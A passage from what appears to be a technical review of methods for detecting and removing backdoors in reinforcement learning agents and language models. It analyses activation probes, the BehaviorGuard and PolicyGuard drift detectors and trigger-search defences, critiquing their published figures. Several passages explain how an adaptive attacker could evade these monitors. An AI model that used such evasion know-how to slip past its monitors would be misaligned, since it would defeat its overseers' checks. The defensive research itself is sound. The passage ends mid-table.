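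Each model's average AUC was between 0.40 and 0.67, far below the original's 0.99. Results for individual backdoors ranged from 0.11 to 0.85. Averaged over the six models, the AUC was 0.74 for compliance with harmful requests and 0.44 for misjudged sentiment. This difference may be partly because questions about danger and deceit are more relevant to the first behaviour than the second.

An AUC well below 0.5 means a probe separates the prompts but ranks them in the wrong order. On the Llama model, for example, the AUC for misjudged sentiment was 0.26, so reversing the direction would have raised it to 0.74. A defender would need triggered prompts to know to reverse it.

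These results do not contradict Anthropic's, because the models and training were different. Mahmoud and colleagues planted most of their backdoors by training adapters, and went through the training data only once. Such backdoors may leave a less prominent trace, which would fit the warning in Anthropic's note. The original AUC is therefore a poor guide to what a defender should expect from an unknown model.

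Mahmoud and colleagues got better results by using one known backdoor. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, rewrites each set of activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers compared a clean model with a backdoored copy that complied with harmful requests, selected the ten features that differed most on triggered prompts, and trained a classifier on them. Without retraining, the classifier detected other backdoors with average AUCs between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. The defender must plant one backdoor, which is far less work than producing many.

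The averages seem to take the better of two kinds of classifier for each model, and a defender could not make that choice without triggered prompts. The best single feature for each backdoor averaged higher, between 0.70 and 0.87, but a defender could not identify it in advance either. The method also depends on the new backdoor working like the known one. When Mahmoud and colleagues planted a backdoor in which the year 2027 biased answers towards one country, the features that their other backdoors shared did not respond strongly.

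A more general objection to probes is that they can find information in a network that the network does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, argues that probes are still worthwhile as safety filters, since a filter only has to flag danger, not explain its cause. The objection still matters for an unfamiliar backdoor, because if the information a probe finds is a by-product of one method of planting backdoors, a different method may not produce it.

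### From language models to lava agents

The language models in these tests got their backdoors from fine-tuning on example texts or, in one case, from direct edits to the weights. A reinforcement learning policy gets its backdoor from rewards or altered experience, and a lava agent cannot take a question as input. The evidence that generic contrasts would work on such an agent is therefore indirect.

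A rough equivalent is possible. The defender could place the agent in front of ordinary lava and in front of the green square, record its activations in both positions, and subtract one average from the other:

u = mean of h facing lava − mean of h facing the goal.

Both positions occur without the trigger, so the defender needs no backdoored examples. The defender hopes the score will rise when the agent is about to do something harmful.

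The backdoored agent's score might instead fall when the trigger appears, because the agent may have learned to treat lava in a cross as a kind of goal. During training, Vyas and colleagues rewarded it for entering lava at a cross, and this reward mimicked the one for reaching the goal. A clean agent's score would probably stay high there. This difference might be informative, but the defender would have to decide in advance which way the score should move, and a wrong guess would produce AUCs below 0.5, like some of those that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Only tests on real agents could show which direction is right.

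Both kinds of detector also need access to the inside of the network, so a buyer with only a query interface cannot use them.

### What clean runs can calibrate

The more clean episodes a defender has, the more precisely they can set the false alarm rate. If they choose a threshold that 3 per cent of 1,000 clean episodes exceed, the true rate is likely to be within about one percentage point of 3 per cent. With 10,000 episodes, it is likely to be within about 0.3 points.

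This holds only while later runs resemble the calibration runs. A delivery robot calibrated in summer may produce unusual activations in snow. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that clean baselines like theirs may need recalibration when an agent meets new opponents or its policy changes.

Harmless cases that resemble an attack are particularly difficult because an ordinary clean sample may contain very few of them. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested activation probes on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model agent reads. Probes trained in the standard way, with labelled attacks, flagged a median of 98 per cent of harmless look-alikes in applications they had seen during training. Adding closely matched harmless examples to the training data greatly reduced these false alarms, but the probes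 then missed more attacks in new applications. A similar test of the lava detector would use layouts that nearly form a cross, such as a T.

A defender cannot estimate the miss rate from trigger-free runs. Two backdoored agents could have identical activations on those runs, so the defender would give both a limit of eight outliers per step. If the first agent produces 20 outliers when the cross appears and the second produces three, the detector will catch every triggered episode of the first but almost none of the second's, and those only by chance. No number of trigger-free runs would distinguish the agents, because they differ only when the trigger is present.

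An attacker could try to produce the second kind of agent on purpose. While planting the backdoor, they could penalise activations that fall outside their normal range on triggered steps, much as Xu and colleagues' attacker added a detector's score to its training loss. It is an open question whether an agent could still learn the backdoor under this penalty. *Neural Chameleons*, a 2025 paper cited by Mahmoud and colleagues, found that language models can learn to evade activation monitors they have not encountered before. In Abad and colleagues' review, only about 58 per cent of the proposed defences considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.

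### One triggered episode in 1,000

Like Sanna's classifier for language model agents, the activation detector would raise mostly false alarms when triggered episodes are rare, even if its published rates hold for a new agent. If 100 of 100,000 episodes contain the trigger, a detector with a 92 per cent detection rate and a 3 per cent false alarm rate flags 92 of them, along with 2,997 of the 99,900 normal episodes. Only about 3 per cent of the 3,089 alarms are real.

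The same two rates give very different results as the share of triggered episodes changes:

| Triggered episodes | Share of alarms that are real | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 0.94 |
| 1 in 10 | 77% | 0.84 |
| 1 in 100 | 24% | 0.38 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 0.06 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.01 |

The published F1 of 0.94 corresponds to the first row, with equal numbers of triggered and normal episodes. That balance is reasonable for an experiment but unrealistic for a deployed agent. An attacker who can set off the trigger at will might use it only once, when it would do the most damage.

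The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after each one. A driver who takes over the car at every alarm would do so about 30 times without cause in 1,000 trips, and might well have stopped paying attention by the time a real trigger appeared. If one episode in 1,000 is triggered, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent for half of the alarms to be real. The defender could set the threshold for that rate using clean runs, by choosing a value that about nine in 10,000 of them exceed. This stricter threshold would also miss more triggers, and the defender could not tell from the clean runs how many more.

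Counting alarms is also a poor way to tell whether a policy is backdoored. In 1,000 episodes, a clean agent would set off about 30 alarms, give or take five, and a backdoored agent that met its trigger once would set off about 31.

The alarms are more useful if someone can review recordings afterwards. The detector flags about 31 in 1,000 episodes, which a person could watch in an afternoon. The reviewer could narrow the search further by looking only at flagged episodes in which the agent failed. Vyas and colleagues' agents failed in about 5 per cent of normal episodes, so if failures and false alarms were unrelated, only one or two normal episodes in 1,000 would have both. If triggered episodes always ended in lava, about 38 per cent of the flagged failures would be triggered episodes. The true figure is probably lower, because a confused agent is likely to fail and produce odd activations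 at the same time. But a reviewer who noticed the cross in one of these recordings could reproduce it in a simulator to generate as many labelled triggered episodes as they needed.

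## Comparing an agent's actions with its normal behaviour

A buyer who can only query an agent cannot see its activations but can record its actions. If a trigger makes the agent behave unusually, someone who knows its normal behaviour may notice. Two detectors published in 2026 look for such unusual behaviour. BehaviorGuard, by Yu and colleagues, uses the probability the agent assigns to each action. PolicyGuard, by Guo and Huang, needs only the observations and the actions taken. Both learn what is normal from runs without the trigger.

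### BehaviorGuard's drift score

For each action k, BehaviorGuard takes the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k of the probability that the action received on normal runs. If the action has probability p_{t,k} at step t of a new run, the drift score for that step is

D_t = ½ Σ_k [(p_{t,k} − μ_k) / σ_k]².

For example, a toy car can speed up, hold its speed or brake. On normal runs, the probabilities of these actions have means of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. At a step with probabilities of 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07, the deviations are 0.5, −0.2 and −0.6 standard deviations. The score is half the sum of their squares, or about 0.3. If a trigger changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the deviations are −4, −1 and 10, and the score is 58.5. Braking contributes 50 of that because its probability normally varies little.

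The average score is always half the number of actions (1.5 for the car) over the runs used to calculate the means and standard deviations, since each squared deviation averages 1.

The score does not account for what the agent is looking at. For example, an agent with two actions might give "forward" a probability of 0.9 on half of its normal steps and 0.1 on the other half. Each action's probability then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so every normal step scores 1. A triggered step on which the agent walks forward into lava with probability 0.9 also scores 1. The method should therefore work best when the attacker chooses an action that the agent rarely takes.

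To judge a whole run, BehaviorGuard combines the mean of its drift scores with its tail share, the proportion of steps whose scores are rare on normal runs. It measures rarity by kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve over each recorded score and averages the curves:

f(D) = (1/Nh) Σ_i K((D − D_i)/h).

Here D_1 to D_N are the recorded scores, K is the bell curve and h is its width. With recorded scores of 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 3.4 and a width of 0.5, the density is 0.38 at a score of 1 and practically zero at 58.5. A step counts towards the tail if its density is below the 5th percentile of the densities on normal runs. (The recorded scores should come from normal runs, though Yu and colleagues' formulas leave this open. If they came from the run under test, a trigger that stayed on throughout would make high scores common, and few steps would count as rare.)

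The defender then expresses the mean and the tail share as z_mean and z_tail, their distances from the averages for normal runs in standard deviations. The combined score is

S = (z_mean + z_tail) / √2.

Suppose normal 100-step runs of the car have a mean drift of 1.5 (standard deviation 0.2) and a tail share of 5 per cent (standard deviation 2 points). In a run with ten triggered steps, the mean drift is about 7.2 and the tail share about 14.5 per cent. These are 28.5 and 4.75 standard deviations above normal, so S is 23.5. The threshold is the 95th percentile of S on normal runs, which would probably be around 2.

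### Tests in games

Yu and colleagues tested BehaviorGuard on four Atari games with the pixel-patch attacks of Kiourti and colleagues, and on teams of cooperating agents with a texture as the trigger. They also tested it on three two-player contests between simulated bodies, such as sumo wrestling, using the attack from *BACKDOORL* (2021), in which an opponent's movements trigger the backdoor. The AUC was above 0.90 in every Atari game. In the two-player contests, it was between 0.96 and 0.98 on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes.

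The two-player figures depend on an extra statistic, the average change in density from one step to the next. Without it, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.84. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the full method caught 88 to 92 per cent of triggered episodes, compared with 45 to 52 per cent without the statistic.

BehaviorGuard can also intervene during a run. If the drift score exceeds the 95th percentile of normal scores on five consecutive steps, BehaviorGuard starts replacing the agent's action half the time with the most common action at that step number in normal runs. In Breakout, the patch cut the agent's average score from 445 to 33, and BehaviorGuard raised it to 518.

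Yu and colleagues compared this recovery with that of seven other defences, including plain retraining. They did not compare detection rates, so their results do not show whether BehaviorGuard detects backdoors better than the others. SHINE, which reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent, did slightly better in Breakout, at 571, but took 6.75 hours, while BehaviorGuard took 35 minutes. When the attacker kept the poisoned rewards within the game's normal range, BehaviorGuard recovered all of the lost performance on average, and SHINE recovered 72 per cent.

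Choosing a replacement by step number makes sense in a game that unfolds in much the same way each time. In a randomly generated lava grid, the most common twelfth action in earlier runs would not help identify the right one. Five steps is also a long wait there, because the lava agent of Vyas and colleagues apparently saw the cross for only about three steps before the episode ended. Other games allow more time, as Guo and Huang found that backdoored agents typically needed at least seven malicious steps in a row to fail in Atari games, and at least ten in two-player games.

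### Traces without a trigger

Yu and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that a backdoored policy inevitably drifts even when no trigger is present. They argue that the policy has to bias its action probabilities to ensure the backdoor activates. If so, a defender could find a backdoored agent before anyone triggers it. Trigger-free runs of clean and backdoored agents would also differ enough to raise the limit on how well a classifier can separate them.

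The claim seems to conflict with the attacker's aim of making the backdoored policy match a clean one on inputs without the trigger. Elsewhere in the paper, Yu and colleagues write that the backdoored policy "remains indistinguishable from a clean model on benign inputs".

Theoretical work supports the idea that an attacker could make a backdoored agent behave normally until the trigger appears. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, describe an attack that edits the agent's recorded experience. It inserts the trigger at a step where the agent did something valuable, then replaces the recorded action with the attacker's chosen one. They prove that, in an idealised version of this attack, a policy is optimal on the poisoned task's trigger-free states exactly when it is optimal on the clean task. If the clean task has only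 one optimal policy, a perfectly trained backdoored agent would therefore act just like a perfectly trained clean one until the trigger appeared.

The proof assumes that triggered observations never occur in the normal environment. It therefore doesn't cover a trigger such as a cross of lava that the grid can produce by itself, in which case the two tasks conflict. Real training is also imperfect, and a network uses the same weights for normal and triggered observations, so learning one response can disturb the other. Drift without a trigger may well be common in practice, but it isn't inevitable.

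Guo and Huang built a cruder kind of backdoor, which they call hard-coded. It runs a clean policy and, when the trigger appears, switches to a separate policy that fails. Without the trigger, its action probabilities are exactly those of the clean policy. A supplier could hide the switch by letting buyers only query the policy, but a buyer who received the program might find it by reading the code.

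The evidence for the claim is a comparison of drift scores in Breakout and sumo. The backdoored agents' scores were more spread out than the clean agents' in Breakout and more concentrated in sumo. Yu and colleagues do not state whether the trigger was present in these runs. The two-player AUCs don't test the claim either, because they compare clean episodes with triggered ones.

The narrower spread in the sumo result could come from learning by imitation rather than from the backdoor. The *BACKDOORL* attack builds its agent by training a network to imitate recorded episodes of a hand-made agent that switches between a winning and a failing policy. A clean agent trained by imitation would therefore be the right comparison. More generally, a convincing test would run many clean and backdoored agents without triggers and check that the two groups differ by more than clean agents differ among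 themselves.

### Whose normal runs?

BehaviorGuard's means, deviations and thresholds come from what Yu and colleagues call "clean executions", but they don't say which policy produced these runs. Their defender has only the suspect policy, so the runs probably come from that policy, without triggers present. If so, the method needs no labelled policies.

On that reading, however, BehaviorGuard cannot find a backdoor in trigger-free runs. The toy car's average drift would be 1.5 and its tail share 5 per cent whether or not it had a backdoor, because the defender would calculate both baselines from the same car. About 5 per cent of its normal runs would exceed the threshold in either case. The method could detect a backdoor once it became active, but could not determine beforehand whether an agent had one.

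The defender can make a comparison without the trigger if the normal runs come from another policy known to be clean, but that policy is a labelled example, and one is unlikely to be enough. A second clean car might prefer to hold its speed and give the three actions probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Measured against the first car, it would score 4 at every such step, well above the average of 1.5, because it drives differently. The defender would need several trusted agents to learn how much clean ones vary, and a buyer who already has good clean agents for a task may have little reason to buy another.

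So the claim about traces without a trigger requires trusted policies, but the setting Yu and colleagues describe has none. Their detection figures for triggered episodes are consistent with either source of normal runs.

Even the suspect policy's own runs are a safe baseline only if they contain no triggers, and a malicious simulator could insert some. In Rathbun and colleagues' attack on simulated robots, triggers appeared in 1 per cent of training steps. Triggers at that rate in the car's baseline would widen the range that counts as normal, lowering a triggered step's score from 58.5 to about 32. At 10 per cent, the score would fall to about 7.

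### Posterior variance in PolicyGuard

Guo and Huang measure how unfamiliar a step is with a Gaussian process, a method of prediction that gives each estimate a variance. Someone who draws a temperature map from scattered weather stations can be confident near a station but is guessing far from one. A Gaussian process expresses this in numbers. It assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, and PolicyGuard defines the similarity of two inputs h and h′ as

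k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2γ²),

which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant γ sets how quickly it falls.

In the simplest case, the variance is 1 everywhere before the process has any data. After one exact measurement at z, the variance at h, called the posterior variance, becomes 1 − k(h, z)². With γ = 1, it is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 from z and more than 0.999 at a distance of 3. With many measurements, it is 1 − kᵀK⁻¹k, where the vector k contains the similarity of h to each measured point and the matrix K contains the similarities between the measured points.

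In PolicyGuard, a recurrent network reads each observation and action in turn and summarises the run so far, and this summary is the input to a Gaussian process. Guo and Huang fit the network and the process together to predict each episode's final reward, using 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps from a clean environment. The fitting therefore uses no backdoor labels or examples of triggered behaviour. Comparing every new step with up to 4 million old ones would be slow, so the process learns a set of representative points instead, 100 for Atari games and 600 for two-player games.

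The model was designed for complete episodes, but a run-time detector has to judge step t before it knows what comes next. PolicyGuard fills the gap with pseudo-trajectories:

1. Take the suspect run up to and including step t.
2. Attach the later steps of a stored reference run, and repeat this with many other reference runs.
3. Compute the posterior variance at step t for each of the resulting runs.
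4. Discard the lowest and highest quarters of these values and average the rest.

If eight pseudo-trajectories give variances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.40, the score is 0.04, and the outlier of 0.40 does not affect it. Guo and Huang found that performance fell with fewer than 64 pseudo-trajectories. The network's summary at step t depends only on earlier steps, so the borrowed endings cannot change it. They still matter because the Gaussian process has a second part that compares whole episodes.

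Guo and Huang offer a proof that triggered steps have a higher expected variance than normal ones. The proof assumes that triggered steps lie farther than normal ones from all the representative points, which is most of what a defender would want to establish. Even with that assumption, the conclusion doesn't always follow. If two representative points have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, a step with a similarity of 0.8 to both has a variance of 0.33, by the formula above. A step that is less similar to both, at 0.75 and 0.5, has a lower variance of 0.28. Steps far from every point do have a variance near 1, so the gap in the proof matters more for subtle deviations than for large ones.

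### Seven games

The table gives PolicyGuard's AUC over single steps for backdoors that an agent learned in training and for hard-coded ones. The last column gives SHINE's AUC on the learned backdoors.

| Game | Trigger | Learned backdoor | Hard-coded backdoor | SHINE, learned backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Pixel patch | 0.857 | 0.861 | 0.811 |
| Breakout | Pixel patch | 0.869 | 0.878 | 0.817 |
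| Space Invaders | Pixel patch | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.829 |
| Run-To-Goal, ants | Opponent's actions | 0.766 | 0.827 | 0.781 |
| Run-To-Goal, humans | Opponent's actions | 0.895 | 0.904 | 0.789 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | Opponent's actions | 0.896 | 0.901 | 0.802 |
| Sumo | Opponent's actions | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.816 |

For learned backdoors, the mean is 0.856 for altered observations and 0.859 for adversarial opponents. SHINE did worse in every game but one, even though it saw complete episodes. STRIP, a defence borrowed from image classification, averaged 0.900 on the three Atari games, but it needs the agent's action probabilities and fell to 0.482 on hard-coded backdoors.

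The only triggered steps in the test were the first four after each trigger appeared, so these results measure early warning, while someone could still step in. PolicyGuard only raises the alarm and leaves the response to another system.

Guo and Huang describe building the baseline model from the suspect's own normal runs, which would require no labelled policies. In their tests, though, they fitted the model to runs from policies other than those being evaluated, and they do not state whether these other policies were all clean. If they were, the tests relied on labelled policies, which the method is supposed to do without. A buyer who fits the model to the suspect's own runs might get better results, since the normal steps would match more closely, but the published figures don't measure this.

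Guo and Huang also drew their 10,000 test steps evenly from runs of benign and backdoored policies. If all the normal steps came from benign agents, part of the AUC could reflect differences between agents that are unrelated to the trigger. The results for hard-coded backdoors are reassuring because PolicyGuard detected them at least as well as learned ones, even though a hard-coded agent is identical to a clean one until the trigger appears.

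A detector with an AUC of 0.86 still raises many false alarms. Against the attack by Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, PolicyGuard caught 75 per cent of triggered steps in Pong and 80 per cent in Breakout, with false alarm rates of about 10 per cent. At that rate, a clean 200-step run would produce about 20 false alarms. Guo and Huang write in their summary for general readers that the system rarely raises false alarms, which seems to understate the rate.

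### Rain, emergency stops and the time of day

Each detector flags behaviour that was rare or absent in its baseline, whether or not a backdoor caused it. A clean agent could therefore set off an alarm when its environment changes, either in what the agent observes, as when a car trained by day drives at night, or in how the world responds, as when the tyres have less grip. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes these two kinds of change.

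Suppose the toy car brakes more readily in the rain, and its probabilities become 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. Its drift score then stays at 6.6, more than four times the normal average, until the rain stops. Now suppose a child runs into the road, and the car gives probabilities of 0.95 to braking, 0.02 to speeding up and 0.03 to holding its speed. That step scores 165, nearly three times the score of the triggered step in the earlier example. If the guard stepped in, it would sometimes replace the emergency stop with whatever the car usually did at that point in a run, probably speeding up.

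PolicyGuard has the same difficulty with rare states. Its variance for a harmless event should shrink as more examples of it enter the baseline, but an event that occurs once in 10 million steps has only about a one-in-three chance of appearing in 4 million recorded steps. Guo and Huang added random noise to the observations and found that detection held up at magnitudes up to 0.2 but dropped considerably beyond that. They did not test a lasting change such as new weather. In the two-player games, they treat the opponent's policy as fixed, so a legitimate opponent with an unfamiliar style might look like an attack.

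A related field, out-of-distribution detection, aims to detect exactly these changes. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and Foerster (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, define its target as situations that an agent did not encounter in training. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors fitted to normal runs of a simulated moon lander. Several accurately detected corrupted observations and abrupt switches in operating conditions, but delayed observations and altered effects of actions were harder to detect. Someone looking only for backdoors would count all of these detections as false alarms.

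Detectors can raise false alarms because their scores drift over a normal run. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) took clean episodes and labelled the last two-thirds of each as faulty. Eight of 15 detectors separated these "faulty" steps from the earlier ones. In the moon lander study, one detector's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when the test compared faulty and clean runs at the same step number.

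This could affect the results for both backdoor detectors. The patch made Kiourti and colleagues' Breakout agents lose a life very quickly, so triggered episodes may contain little besides the opening of the game, while clean ones include the later stages. In Guo and Huang's tests, the trigger had a 20 per cent chance of appearing at each step, so it would appear within the first 20 steps in about 99 per cent of runs. If they drew normal steps from all parts of the runs, they were mostly comparing early steps with later ones, which could have raised or lowered the AUC.

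The remedy is to keep a separate mean and standard deviation for each step number. Mittag and colleagues did this in their own detector and also averaged its scores over 20 steps. Its false alarm rate was the lowest of the 15 detectors, but still 12.8 per cent at a threshold that caught 95 per cent of faulty steps.

When conditions change permanently, the defender can recalibrate the detector on new runs of normal behaviour, but must know that those runs are free of triggers. If the trigger is part of the new conditions, such as snow on the road, recalibrating in snow would make the detector classify the backdoored behaviour as normal.

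### Continuous actions and adaptive attackers

BehaviorGuard's score needs a probability for each action in a fixed list. A robot that sets the force at each joint has no such list, and Yu and colleagues leave the extension to continuous actions for future work. This is puzzling because their two-player games have continuous actions, and they do not explain what replaced the probabilities there. PolicyGuard does not need these probabilities because it reads the chosen forces as numbers. Guo and Huang's main reservations are that it needs a clean environment and that they tested it only in simulation, without the noisy sensors and changing conditions of a real robot.

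Guo and Huang tested attackers who know about the detector. In two of the two-player games, the attacker designed the malicious behaviour by adding noise to the agent's normal actions, and kept the noise small enough for the posterior variance to stay at its normal level. The agent learned the backdoor only when triggers appeared in more than 40 per cent of the training data, but it then played noticeably worse without the trigger and the variance rose well above normal. In Breakout, the attacker instead designed a patch to keep the variance low. After they refitted the model, the AUC was 0.837, slightly below the usual 0.869. They conclude that an attacker cannot combine an effective backdoor with good play and a low variance, but two strategies and three games are limited evidence for such a general claim.

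Yu and colleagues have not yet tested an attacker who tries to minimise drift. Such an attacker could train the backdoored agent to imitate a clean agent's action probabilities on normal observations, much as Berta and colleagues' attacker did with image classifiers. That would weaken any trace in trigger-free runs. The run-time guard could be even easier to avoid, because it steps in only after five high scores in a row. A backdoor that misbehaved on four steps and acted normally on the fifth would not set it off.

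## Searching for the trigger

The detectors of abnormal activations and actions can only catch a backdoor once its trigger appears, but a defender with a simulator can search for the trigger. If a policy has a backdoor, some input makes it fail badly, so its reward should drop when the defender finds that input. The defender can use the reward in place of a label, because it shows which inputs do harm even if nobody knows whether the agent is backdoored.

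For a two-player game, Chen and colleagues, who developed Plan2Cleanse, express the search as choosing the opponent's actions over T steps to maximise the expected value of

−r₁ − γr₂ − γ²r₃ − … − γ^(T−1)r_T,

where r_t is the suspect agent's reward at step t and γ, which is at most 1, gives later steps less weight. Nobody could try every sequence. A humanoid player in the games below sets 17 numbers at each step, or 170 over ten steps, and allowing only three values for each number gives about 10⁸¹ sequences. The search has to learn from inputs that hurt the agent a little and so hint at where to look next.

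This approach is called trigger inversion when it is used on other kinds of network. Reese and colleagues report that it worked in more than half of TrojAI's rounds, though it assumes that the trigger is small and consistent.

### Training an opponent to make the agent fail

PolicyCleanse, which Guo and colleagues released in 2022 and published in 2023, was the first method to search for triggers in two-player games. It targets the *BACKDOORL* attack, in which an opponent's movements activate the backdoor. The defender trains a new opponent whose only aim is to make the suspect do badly:

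1. Fix the game's random starting conditions (its seed) and let the opponent play N steps against the suspect, which no longer learns. N is 40 for four-legged robots called ants and 10 for humanoids.
2. Make the opponent stand still for 50 more steps and add up the suspect's reward.
3. Give the opponent +1,000 if that total is abnormally low and −1,000 if it is not. At each of the first N steps, also give it the negative of the suspect's reward.
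4. Update the opponent by ordinary reinforcement learning and repeat, for up to 2,500 rounds.
5. Run the whole search again with other seeds, and flag the suspect if any search finds a trigger.

The wait in step 2 is needed because a triggered agent takes time to fail. Guo and colleagues found that the agent's first step after the trigger gives little information, but the cumulative reward after about 40 steps separates failing agents from normal ones.

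A humanoid counts as triggered if it falls over. For ants, the defender first runs the suspect 500 times against an opponent that does nothing. From these runs the defender takes the median reward and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median. The cut-off is

median − 4 × 1.4826 × MAD.

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the rewards follow a bell curve. With rewards of 46, 47, 49, 50 and 52, the median is 49, the MAD is 2 and the cut-off is 37.1.

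Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and classified all of them correctly. Individual searches failed much more often. After 2,000 rounds, as few as 11.6 per cent of seeds led to a trigger for ants and 36.6 per cent for humanoids. At 11.6 per cent, a defender needs 25 seeds for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. In another test, three seeds were enough to detect every backdoored agent. That result is hard to reconcile with the low rates unless they come from agents that respond to the trigger by standing still or moving at random, which Guo and colleagues found harder to detect. A search of 1,000 rounds took about two and a half hours on one graphics card.

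Even with no false alarms among 50 clean agents, the true false alarm rate for a game could be as high as 5.8 per cent. The result for ants is slightly surprising. If their rewards followed a bell curve, a reward would fall at least four standard deviations below average about once in 32,000 runs, so 500 searches of 2,500 rounds each, or 1.25 million rounds, would produce about 40 accidental "triggers". The clean ants' rewards presumably have fewer extreme values than a bell curve.

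### Inputs that the agent overvalues

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, a different team from the one behind Plan2Cleanse, start from the attacker's rewards, which should have taught the agent to expect a high reward when the trigger is present. BIRD therefore looks for a change Δ to the observation that maximises the reward the agent expects:

Σ_s ρ(s) Σ_a π(a | s + Δ) Q(s + Δ, a).

Here ρ(s) is how often the agent visits state s, π is the probability that it takes action a when it sees the altered observation, and Q is its own estimate of the reward that will follow.

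Many meaningless changes could also raise Q, so BIRD penalises large changes and scattered ones. The penalty for scatter sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. If each altered pixel changes by 1, a solid three-by-three patch has a penalty of 12, one for each pixel side along its edge, while nine isolated pixels have a penalty of 36. The search therefore favours solid patches like those used in existing attacks.

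To reach a verdict, the defender adds the restored trigger to every observation and measures the change in actual reward:

φ = (reward with Δ − reward without Δ) / η_max,

where η_max is the largest reward difference in the environment. BIRD flags the policy if φ is −0.9 or lower. If η_max is 300 and the trigger cuts the reward from 298 to 8, φ is −0.97. A clean agent's estimates came from honest rewards, so the change that most raises them should help the agent or make little difference.

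The BIRD team tested the method in ten environments against three attacks, with five backdoored and five clean policies in each scenario. F1 was 1.00 in a team game based on StarCraft, 0.909 in the Atari game Qbert and 0.667 in You-Shall-Not-Pass, where one humanoid tries to get past another. Flagging all ten policies as backdoored would also give 0.667. If each score comes from a single test of ten policies, 0.909 means the method caught all five backdoored policies and wrongly flagged one clean one, and 0.667 also requires at least one false alarm. The team chose the threshold of −0.9 to rule out false alarms, but some apparently still occurred.

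The results in Space Invaders suggest that the search is also somewhat erratic. The team tried several kinds of patch, each time with the same five clean policies. F1 was 1.0 for the standard patch (no false alarms), 0.909 for a circle (one) and 0.833 for a larger square (two). The verdict on a clean policy should not depend on which backdoored policies are in the same test, so repeating the search probably changes some verdicts.

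The paper also compares φ with an older measure, the size of the restored trigger. At the threshold the paper calls best, the older measure scored 0.571, 0.347 and 0.263 in three scenarios. A threshold loose enough to flag everything would have scored 0.667, so these cannot be the best possible scores, and the advantage of φ is smaller than it appears.

BIRD's repairs worked well even though its detection scores were mixed. It resets the 10 to 30 neurons that the restored trigger activates most, then retrains the agent with that trigger present and the task's normal rewards, while keeping its other behaviour close to the original. In Breakout, the real patch cut the average score from 298 to 8, and the repaired agents scored 269 with the patch present. The reset helps because the restored trigger, though seldom identical to the real one, activates many of the same neurons. In the StarCraft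 game, repaired teams won 90.7 per cent of triggered games with the reset and 6.7 per cent without it.

The defender needs the agent's policy, its value network, and a clean environment. An agent can act without its value network, so a supplier could leave the network out or replace it with one from a clean agent.

### Working back from failed runs

*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) looks for the trigger in runs where the agent has failed. The defender records runs in the environment where the agent operates, which the attacker may also be able to reach. A model learns to predict each run's final reward and weights each step by its influence on the result. In a failed run, the steps with the largest weights are most likely to contain the trigger. Guo and Huang later adapted the same kind of model for PolicyGuard.

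The defender then works out which parts of the observation determined the agent's action at those steps by hiding as much as possible without changing the action. Suppose the agent sees an 84 by 84 pixel screen and still moves up when all but nine pixels in one corner are hidden. Those nine pixels are the suspected trigger, and their average values across those steps give its pattern. For patch triggers, SHINE discards candidates that cover more than a small share of the observation, such as 5 per cent.

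SHINE needs runs in which the trigger appears, so it is more useful for investigating an attack than for checking a policy before buying it. Yuan and colleagues call it a "postmortem" defence and report that 20 failed runs are enough, even when the trigger appears "very infrequently". In that test, however, the trigger had a 10 per cent chance of appearing at each step, so a 50-step run would contain it 99.5 per cent of the time. If it appeared in one run in 10,000, collecting 20 examples would take about 200,000 runs. If the agent also failed in 5 per cent of normal runs, like the lava agents of Vyas and colleagues, those 20 examples would be mixed with about 10,000 ordinary failures.

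Its detection figures measure how closely the restored trigger matches the real one, again as an F1 score. The scores were 0.998 for Pong, 0.936 for the StarCraft game and 0.930 for You-Shall-Not-Pass. Neural Cleanse, a trigger search designed for image classifiers, scored 0.268 for Pong.

With SHINE, the defender doesn't classify policies but retrains every agent to do well when the suspected trigger is present, while limiting how far its behaviour can move from the original. In Pong, this raised a backdoored agent's average score in the poisoned environment from −0.01 to 0.73, slightly above its original trigger-free score of 0.68. Clean agents changed little. In Breakout, for example, trigger-free scores fell from 27.5 to 26.3. A defender who is able to retrain every agent doesn't need a threshold for classifying one as backdoored, or labelled policies to set that threshold.

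### Retests in 2026

Chen and colleagues reran PolicyCleanse alongside random search and their own Plan2Cleanse, which plans the opponent's moves instead of training a new policy. Plan2Cleanse builds a tree of possible actions. At each state it tries either a random new action or one close to the most damaging action so far, then simulates what follows. It estimates an action's damage as the immediate loss plus the worst outcome found after it, so the search returns to promising branches.

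The table shows the percentage of 500 seeds for which each method found at least one trigger within 1,000 episodes. The mobile network rows differ in how readily the backdoor responds to its trigger.

| Environment | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-To-Goal, ants | 58.6 | 59.5 | 94.6 |
| Run-To-Goal, humanoids | 3.0 | 60.9 | 99.7 |
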